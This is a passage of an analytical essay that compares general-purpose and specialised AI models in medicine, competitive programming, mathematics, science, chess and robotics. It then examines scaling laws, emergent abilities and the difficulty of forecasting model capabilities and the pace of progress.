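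Earlier work had reached the opposite conclusion. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) reported that open medical models beat general ones of the same size on every reasoning dataset it used, citing ClinicalCamel-70B against LLaMA-2-70B as one example. Jeong and colleagues tested the same pair and found no consistent improvement. The two teams used different questions, but Jeong and colleagues also show that medical training can look more useful than it is when researchers give every model the same prompt and don't account for chance. An extended version of their study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), added three more medical models and questions about clinical notes. On the notes, the medical versions won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%.

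Newer results are mostly similar. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from real clinical practice, found that most medical models scored lower than their general-purpose counterparts. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests whether models can judge the quality of biomedical papers, found a significant difference in only one pair of medical and general-purpose models. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models on questions chosen to avoid overlap with their training data. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model.

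Medical images are an exception. MedGemma, a family of small open models that Google adapted from its general Gemma 3, beat much larger general models on these images, according to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*. The smallest MedGemma cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in that comparison.

### Two studies of one medical product

The products doctors buy combine a model with a search system, a choice of sources and a layout. In June 2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence, a tool that answers physicians' questions from the medical literature, with the leading general models and reached opposite conclusions.

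Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, found that general models did better than two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). They put 500 benchmark questions to both tools and three general models, and used a panel of AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the answers in training. The team then added 100 real questions from physicians, with three doctors from a group of 12 rating each answer, and the general models still did better. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and accused the team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the hospital had asked for access to its software and been refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the team disclosed what the rules required.

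Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that a specialised system, OpenEvidence, outperformed three general-purpose models. They used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence in one week of June. Doctors in the matching specialty compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won exceeded the share it lost by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 (−1.5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−2.1) won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin.

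OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors who completed it. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 (1.2%) finished. But none of the authors is affiliated with the company, and one analysed the data without knowing which system was which.

The source of the questions may matter more than the funding. The general models did better on the NYU team's real questions, which came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, while OpenEvidence did better on the questions that Feng and colleagues took from OpenEvidence itself. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask the two kinds of tool different things. Adam Rodman, a doctor whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model.

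This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench, a public benchmark, and disagreed there too. When Feng and colleagues' doctors judged the HealthBench answers, OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14.1 points. The NYU team's use of AI judges doesn't obviously explain the disagreement either, since AI judges in the other study usually chose the same best system as the doctors did. Feng and colleagues also gave the general models little help with prompts, which may have lowered their scores. Medprompt, a prompting method, had added almost nine points to GPT-4's score on MedQA. There is good evidence that OpenEvidence serves its own users better than an unadapted chatbot, but much weaker evidence that a hospital could not do as well by adapting a general model.

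### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rare comparison between a general model and a specialised system from the same company, OpenAI. OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It started with its general model o1 and continued reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. They split each problem into its scored parts, had the model write 10,000 programs for each part, and grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs. A scoring rule tuned on earlier contests selected up to 50 programs to submit.

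Under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about average for the human competitors. It would have scored 156 if its 50 programs had been chosen at random. OpenAI later ran its next general model, o3, on the same problems. It sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. With this simple rule, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of roughly 360.

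The same systems' ratings on Codeforces, a site that holds programming contests, show where the improvement came from.

| System | What changed | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | General model | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | More training on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi | Discards programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi | Full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 (early version) | General model with more reinforcement learning | 2724 |

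Specialisation added 541 points to o1's score, mostly through the hand-designed procedure. The next general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without that procedure, so in this case the advantage from the engineering lasted roughly one model generation. o3 had also learned some of the engineers' techniques, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a fast one.

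However, o3 also had more training compute than o1-ioi and, for the IOI test, more recent training data. It was tested after the contest, while o1-ioi competed live. A fairer test would have given o3 the same specialised treatment, but OpenAI's paper doesn't report one.

Developers have continued to specialise since then. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family that scored 304 on contest problems, and 502 after five rounds of refining its answers. Its developers call this model general, but they then used what they had learned to build a system specifically for the 2026 olympiad, where it ran live. A team that wants to win this year's contest still has a reason to specialise, even though a new general model may make its system obsolete by next year.

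### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two purpose-built systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. One solution took three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

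A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both worked within the students' time limit and in ordinary language, without a formal proof system, so the specialised approach had apparently lost its advantage.

However, Google DeepMind also said it had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on olympiad problems. Purpose-built systems had improved too. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that Aristotle, which produces formal proofs, had also solved five problems in 2025. That November, DeepSeek reported the same score for DeepSeekMath-V2, a general model it had trained further on proofs. On these results, general models had caught up with specialised systems but had not overtaken them.

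### Scientific data, chess and robots

General models have done best on tasks that consist of text or code. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested whether broad pre-training works equally well for genomics, satellite images and time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly electricity use. They compared foundation models pre-trained on large amounts of data from a single field with small models trained only on examples of the task itself, on more than 50 tasks in all.

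In genomics, researchers adapted two standard image-processing neural networks to DNA and used a program to choose their settings. The resulting models had an average score of 0.761 over 18 tasks, against 0.725 for the best foundation model. They had at most 10.5 million parameters, while some of the foundation models had 2.5 billion. Without the automated search for settings, the same two networks averaged 0.694 and 0.68, below several foundation models. Many papers had compared new foundation models only with one another or with poorly tuned simple models.

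The time-series result is more surprising, because a century-old method matched or beat every open foundation model in the comparison. The method, linear autoregression, predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Xu and colleagues let it use up to 512 earlier values, where previous tests had allowed only five.

The losing models were themselves specialised by field, so these results don't show how specialised systems compare with ChatGPT. They do weaken the assumption that pre-training transfers as well in every kind of data as it does in language. A later genomics model, AlphaGenome, provides further evidence against that assumption. Google DeepMind released it in June 2025 after training it on labelled laboratory measurements, and reported that it matched or beat the best existing models on 24 of 26 tests of predicting the effects of genetic variants.

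In protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 3's closest competitors since its release in 2024 have been other models trained on molecular data, such as Chai-1 and Boltz-2. In weather forecasting, Google DeepMind's GenCast (December 2024) beat the leading physics-based forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Because this comparison was with a simulation, it provides little evidence about general-purpose AI. The European centre that produces the physics-based forecast began running its own AI model alongside the simulation in February 2025. Microsoft pre-trained its Aurora model on many kinds of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it to predict air pollution or ocean waves. Aurora still counts as a specialised system, as AlphaFold does.

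The gap is largest in chess. The free engine Stockfish plays far better than any human. In August 2025, eight general models played a public tournament, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, judged the winner, o3, to be about as strong as an ordinary club player. General models have improved since, but that makes little difference to anyone who wants good moves, because Stockfish runs on a phone. A general model could call Stockfish as a tool, but the engine would still choose the moves.

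In robotics, specialised systems no longer clearly outperform those built on general-purpose models. In 2023 Google DeepMind compared RT-1, trained on robot data, with RT-2, which started from a general model of images and text. In situations that the robot data did not cover, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. On familiar tasks they did about equally well. Several leading robot models since then, including Physical Intelligence's π0 and Google's Gemini Robotics, also start from pre-trained models of images and text. These models need a great deal of adaptation to control robots, but what they have learned about how objects such as mugs and drawers look seems to carry over.

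### Unequal comparisons

Few of these tests compare models that differ only in specialisation. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that several general models outperformed most medical ones, but warns that the models also differed in generation, scale and overall ability, so the result can't show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. *BRIDGE* attributes part of the medical models' weaker performance to outdated base models.

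Older tests can also overstate the advantage of specialised systems over current general-purpose models. Expert raters gave *GastroGPT*, a model for gastroenterology, an average of 8.1 out of 10 on simulated cases, ahead of Claude at 7.0, Bard at 5.7 and GPT-4 at 5.2. The test used only ten cases, and developers have since replaced all three general-purpose models.

Compute matters in the same way. In *LiveMedBench*, GPT-5.2 outscored much smaller systems. MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, and the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.4%. This second comparison is more useful for a hospital with a fixed budget, although both models scored too low to be of much use on these questions.

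A scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and divide up a task, can affect results more than the choice of model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with and without the best available scaffold on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised average success by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute can't tell whether scaffolds matter less or the benchmark has become too easy. On the programming olympiad, by contrast, o3 overtook o1-ioi, which had an elaborate scaffold, so whether engineers can stay ahead of the next general model seems to depend on the task.

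Special training inside a general model is the hardest confound to detect. Gemini had help with olympiad mathematics, and o3's reinforcement learning may have included many programming problems. Jeong and colleagues suspect something similar in medicine, where general models may already have trained on much of the text that medical developers add later. If so, further medical training fails because the general developer has already done it. This would still favour general-purpose models, since one model can hold the special training for many fields at once. But success on a popular exam would then be weak evidence of performance on tasks that no large developer has trained for.

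### What companies use

Better test scores don't guarantee that businesses will adopt a model. Gartner's *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* forecasts that by 2027 more than half of the generative models enterprises use will be specific to an industry or a business function, up from about 1% in 2023. Gartner argues that specialised models can be smaller, need less computing and make fewer things up. The consultancy sells advice on such decisions and gives no method for its forecast.

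The forecast counts models, not requests, so it could come true even if domain-specific models do little of the work. Suppose a bank has one general assistant that answers a million requests a month, and two fine-tuned models, for mortgage letters and fraud reports, that together answer 10,000. Two-thirds of the bank's models would be domain-specific, but they would handle only about 1% of its requests.

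*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, put enterprise spending on generative AI applications at $19 billion for 2025. About $3.5 billion of that went to products for one industry and $7.3 billion to products for one department, including coding tools. Together these make up 57% of spending, so Gartner's forecast would already have been right if it had covered products rather than models and weighted them by spending. But Menlo's 2024 survey of 600 US companies' IT managers found that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of the models they had in production. The survey is two years old and would miss models that a supplier had fine-tuned before selling them. Neither Menlo nor Gartner is a disinterested source, but Menlo's two figures are consistent if most specialised products run on general models that nobody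 has retrained for the purpose.

Use of both specialised and general-purpose AI products is growing in medicine. Spichak reports that more than 80% of US physicians use AI tools in their practice, and that an estimated 40% use the specialised tool OpenEvidence, according to the company. Many hospitals are introducing chatbots built on general-purpose models.

### Which tasks favour a specialist

The type of data is the best guide to whether a general-purpose or specialised model will perform better. General-purpose models tend to do better on text and code, which developers have in enormous quantities. Public text contains little usable information about DNA, molecular structures and weather measurements, and specialised models tend to do better on these. Images fall in between. General-purpose models can recognise ordinary objects, which helps a robot in a kitchen, but they were trained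 on far fewer X-rays, and MedGemma, a medical model, can outperform them there with a fraction of the computing power.

Even among text tasks, the form of the answer affects whether a general or specialised model does better. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* reports that in 2024 GPT-4 scored 71.3 on finding disease names in medical papers, while the best specialised system scored 90.0, on a scale that penalises both missed and false names. *PsychiatryBench* finds a similar division with newer models. MedGemma, a specialised medical model, beat nearly all the general models at assigning specific psychiatric diagnoses. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on questions that build on one another, where the best general models reached about 96%. A small model is well suited to choosing from a fixed list of labels if it has seen many examples of each, while open-ended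 work draws on the broader knowledge of a large model.

When both systems are good enough, the cost per call matters most to heavy users. A 500-fold saving could determine which system a screening programme chooses if it reads every X-ray in a country.

A few extra points of accuracy can justify a specialised system when the task is narrow and mistakes have serious consequences, as Raghu and colleagues argue. But the specialised system may be the riskier choice when the mistakes that matter come from unusual cases, because its training covered fewer of them. RT-1 and RT-2 performed equally well on tasks they had been trained on, but RT-2 was about twice as likely to succeed when the scene included something unfamiliar.

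## Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

A hospital choosing between two medical models can test both, but it can't test next year's models because nobody has trained them yet. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues argued that developers can predict how well such a model will perform on average, but not which specific abilities it will have. In their view, predictable average performance encourages companies to build large models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen once people use them.

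The argument depends on four features of large generative models. Their average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Their performance on a particular task can still jump. They accept almost any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody types a prompt that calls for it. And they can produce almost any output, so even developers can't be sure what a model will write in reply to a familiar prompt.

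### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers call the prediction error in a scaling law the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 5%, its loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At 50%, the loss is about 0.7. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text excluded from the training data.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed a simple formula. For a model with enough data and the best size for its training compute *C*,

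$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where *L* is the loss and *C<sub>c</sub>* is a constant that depends partly on how the researchers split text into tokens. The constant cancels out when we compare two models:

$$\frac{L(10C)}{L(C)} = 10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$$

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. A loss of 3.0 becomes 2.67, so the model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much compute. The improvement was slow but steady over the range Kaplan and colleagues studied.

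"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported no sign of the trend bending at the largest scales tested, but warned that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero, because no model can perfectly predict what people write next. Later formulas usually add a constant for this unavoidable loss, so that extra compute reduces only the part of the loss above it.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from measurement. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that no earlier theory could predict such exponents for any modern language model. The paper's theory predicts them from how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. It matched experiments on two datasets, but it covers only the case where a shortage of data limits the model. A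 developer who extrapolates from compute is still extending a fitted line without a full explanation for it.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known test of such a forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted its final loss using models trained with at most 1/10,000 as much compute. The prediction was very close to the actual loss, measured on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data.

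The team also tried to predict something more useful, GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. They assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate would follow a power law, as the loss does, and fitted that law to results from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their predictions before training finished. OpenAI published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

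This is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, because the team could have been wrong. But the method needs a pass rate above zero, so the team used only problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method could predict how an existing ability would grow, but not performance on problems that the small models never solved.

Some trends also reversed. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, accuracy had fallen as models grew. GPT-4 did much better than the smaller models, although a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have expected it to do worse.

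### Sudden jumps

Ganguli and colleagues give three examples of abilities that appeared abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A family of Google models that write programs barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when its size roughly doubled.

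Jumps like these are compatible with a smooth average. Ganguli and colleagues compare them to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. A single ability can have very little effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum. If a model goes from guessing among 1,000 answers to being certain of the right one, its loss on those tokens falls by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Its average loss falls by only 0.0000069, which is too small to see on a graph.

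*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The size at which an ability appeared differed between model families. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 began to beat chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion.

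One of their cases shows how a plateau can mislead experts. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested, with good reason, that the cause might be its design, which reads text in only one direction, and they proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both. But more scale turned out to be enough, as Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters.

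### Is the jump in the model or in the scoring?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a bank's agent needs ten steps to calculate a refund, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

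| Accuracy on each step | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy on each step rises by 15 percentage points from one row to the next, but the final score stays near zero for the first two rows and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 refunds, a model with 50% accuracy on each step would probably get none right, so it would seem to lack the ability entirely.

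Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring, so that an answer with one wrong digit earned more credit than an answer with four. Under the new scoring, performance rose steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. In simple image models, they produced apparent emergence by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

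Wei and colleagues had already accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, and had seen the loss on six emergent tasks improve while the scores stayed flat. But partial credit doesn't explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps should rise suddenly, and some jumps occur in classification tasks that have no steps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested two gradual scoring rules on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Performance still stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain point, and then began to improve.

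Chance may explain some of the remaining unpredictability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested small models on adding longer numbers than they had trained on. It reports that, at many sizes, models differing only in their random starting point fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed. A researcher who trains one model of each size might therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) similarly reports that, in language models with up to 410 million parameters, an ability appears abruptly when the model learns to connect the relevant parts of its input, and that the timing varies between training runs. If large models behave the same way, a company may be able to predict what share of runs would succeed, but not whether the single run for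 its flagship model will.

The dispute is partly about words, since Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out real emergent abilities. They showed that a sudden jump in a model's score is weak evidence of a sudden jump in its ability. Du and colleagues' results make it unlikely that scoring explains every such jump.

### What remains surprising

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, the bank would still care about the final score, because a refund with one wrong digit is still wrong. Giving partial credit makes progress easier to predict, but it doesn't make a partly correct answer useful.

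A forecaster could extrapolate the accuracy of each step and calculate the final score from it, but small errors in the forecast for each step produce larger errors in the score. If a model will get 95% of steps right, its score on ten-step refunds will be 60%. A forecast of 93% a step implies a score of 48%, and a forecast of 97% implies 74%. Longer tasks require a more precise forecast of each step's accuracy. For a task of 100 steps, 95% accuracy gives a score of 0.6%, and 99% gives 37%.

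*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested nineteen models on questions that require several steps of reasoning about Korean culture and dates. Final scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute and then rose sharply. A regression fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' scores on every intermediate step, but failed on the last one. In one group of questions, that last step was simple division. The researchers think this happened because errors from earlier steps had accumulated, not because the stronger models had suddenly learned to divide.

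So even if the model improves gradually, a forecaster has to break the task into the right steps beforehand and measure small models on each one. Few people do this for a task that no model can yet perform.

### Predicting task scores from scale

Since 2023, researchers have tried to extend scaling laws from loss to task scores. A common approach first predicts loss from compute, then predicts the task score from the loss. The first step usually works well, so most of the difficulty is in the second.

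*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies one reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong one 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct option falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the answer changes from right to wrong.

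They measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute in five families of models. On a test of school science, the probability of the correct answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they compared that probability with those of the other options, the share fell to about 40%, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The 2023 paper had used the Brier score to turn jumps into smooth curves, but scoring the models' probabilities this way didn't restore the lost predictability.

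Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second stage works. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate. The earlier study had found clearer trends in averages over many tasks than in single tasks, as Ganguli and colleagues' thesis implies.

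Scores on the same task could also follow different trends in two laboratories. On a test of common sense, one set of models improved steadily while another set's scores rose and fell, in experiments that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets appeared to be better for answering questions. Lourie and colleagues had data from only two research projects, and they point out that better methods may yet make task scores more predictable.

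Some of these failures are avoidable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks ability closely if developers keep the training data the same, even when they change the model's size or design. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) predicts scores on 14 popular benchmarks from loss on several kinds of text, with low error on each. This helps a developer who is scaling up a fixed recipe, but is much less useful to outsiders because developers change their data between generations and rarely say how.

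#### Learning from other people's models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by using about 100 that were already public. They noticed that models which do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others. Among 77 of these models, three underlying scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, and a single score for general ability accounted for nearly 80%. Their scaling law for a model *m* from family *f* has two parts:

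$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f \qquad\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

In the first equation, the model's underlying scores, *S*, rise with the logarithm of its training compute, *C*. The slope *θ* measures how efficiently the model family turns compute into ability. The second equation converts the underlying scores into an error rate, *E*, on a harder task. The function *σ*<sup>−1</sup> straightens an S-shaped curve into a line, and *α* and *β* are the same for every family.

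Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from small models, because their many models filled in the part of the curve where performance had seemed to jump.

However, GPT-4 already existed, and they used its scores on standard benchmarks to predict its scores on harder ones. Forecasting a model that hasn't been trained yet also requires the first equation, and nobody knows *θ* in advance for a new family. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also mentions that developers sometimes train their models on material that resembles the tests, which can make scores look more predictable than the abilities behind them.

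#### Lifting scores above zero

A forecaster cannot extrapolate a trend from scores of zero. One remedy is to allow more attempts at each problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a scaling law to such pass rates and treats the number of attempts as a setting that forecasters can adjust to make the trend easier to predict.

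Another remedy is to give the model hints. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models part of a correct solution, for instance with half the words hidden, and measured how scores rose as more was revealed. A bigger hint had a similar effect to a bigger model, so they could fit one formula to both model size and hint size, then set the hint to zero to predict how a larger model would do unaided.

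One experiment used models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version of the method, a stronger model influences the smaller model's choice of words. This version predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times the compute to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%, while a standard scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

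This is a large improvement on the GPT-4 team's method, which had to leave out the hardest problems. But the researchers tested the formula on larger models that already existed, using scores they had held back. Giving hints also requires a benchmark with worked solutions. If nobody has written a test for an ability, a developer has no small-model scores from which to predict whether its next model will have it.

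*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a fixed formula to predict how a model's score will change during training. The network learns from the training histories of other models and bases its predictions on the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. An error of two points is small enough for many engineering decisions. But the network needs the early part of a model's history, so this is closer to predicting the end of a training run than to predicting a model that nobody has begun to train.

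### Abilities that nobody has looked for

All of these methods start with a list of tasks, but users can give general-purpose models tasks that aren't on any list. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token prompts. Most are nonsense, but there are still too many sensible ones for any developer to test them all.

A product can look specialised while most of its abilities stay hidden in this way. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Players found that the right prompts could make it discuss any subject, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities. A forecast of how people would use AI Dungeon based on its intended purpose would have missed this.

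Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on a use they oppose, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. US courts have used a program called COMPAS to make this prediction. The models, which had not been built for this task, received short descriptions of defendants from Florida. Their accuracy rose with size, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, compared with 66% for COMPAS. The largest model was also biased. When the description included race, it was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict a new crime for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white ones; for COMPAS the ratio was 1.92.

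The result would not have appeared on any ordinary benchmark, so someone had to think to test for it. An ability can grow smoothly for years without anyone measuring it, so the result could be a surprise even if neither accuracy nor bias jumped. The dispute over emergence therefore barely affects this part of the thesis.

Individual outputs are also hard to predict. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it instead listed offences committed by other AI systems and got some of the facts wrong. A developer can estimate how often a model will write something rude, and in the researchers' tests this rate rose smoothly with model size. Predicting the particular reply that will embarrass a company is much harder.

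### Abilities added after pre-training

A scaling law for pre-training describes a model before most of its adaptation. In 2023 this seemed to matter little for exam results, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after the reinforcement learning that made it a better assistant. OpenAI concluded that the model's abilities came mainly from pre-training.

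A good forecast of GPT-4's HumanEval score would have been little help in predicting how soon a successor would compete with the best human programmers. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval's problems, but its rating in Codeforces programming contests was 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of competitors. o1, which reasons at length before answering, was rated over 1,200 points higher than GPT-4, and an early version of o3 was rated over 2,300 points higher than GPT-4. The three models may also differ in their pre-training, so we can't attribute the whole gain to later training and longer reasoning.

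The refund example suggests why longer reasoning can help so much. Suppose the agent gets 80% of its steps right, then checks its work and corrects half of its mistakes. Its accuracy on each step rises to 90%, and its share of correct refunds rises from 11% to 35%, without any more pre-training. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats reasoning models as a separate source of emergent abilities for a similar reason, because reinforcement learning and search at run time let them work through problems in ways that earlier models did not.

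The effect of an adaptation technique can also depend on the model's size. Wei and colleagues report that asking models to write out intermediate steps helped with mathematics only in models with at least about 100 billion parameters. In one study, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones. A developer who tried either technique on a small model might reasonably have abandoned it. Other researchers soon got instruction fine-tuning to work on smaller models of a different design, so the technique doesn't always require a large model.

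Sometimes the new technique is only a better way to prompt an existing model. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but researchers did not report until 2022 that it could solve more problems if the prompt told it to reason step by step, with no worked examples. Ruan and colleagues later showed that the benefit of writing out steps is fairly predictable from small models, but they could make that prediction because the technique was already known. In 2020, even a perfect forecast of GPT-3's loss would not have revealed this benefit.

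## Why the pace is hard to predict

Scaling laws don't predict when models will improve. A developer can use Kaplan and colleagues' formula to calculate that ten times as much training compute will cut a model's loss by about 11%, but not whether the tenfold increase will take six months or two years. That depends on money, chips, electricity and data, and on how quickly researchers learn to get better results from the same amount of computing.

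### Inputs that multiply

Forecasters often combine the inputs into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Its growth over a year is roughly

$$g = g_{\text{spending}} \times g_{\text{chips}} \times g_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The three factors are growth in spending on training, growth in the compute that a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how many times less compute a given result needs after a year.

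Efficiency is the least certain of the three. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that it improves by a factor of about 3 a year. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated a factor of 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, estimated 16 to 60. The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 paper estimated how much less compute a model needs to predict text equally well, while an estimate based on what models can do also includes gains from better training after pre-training.

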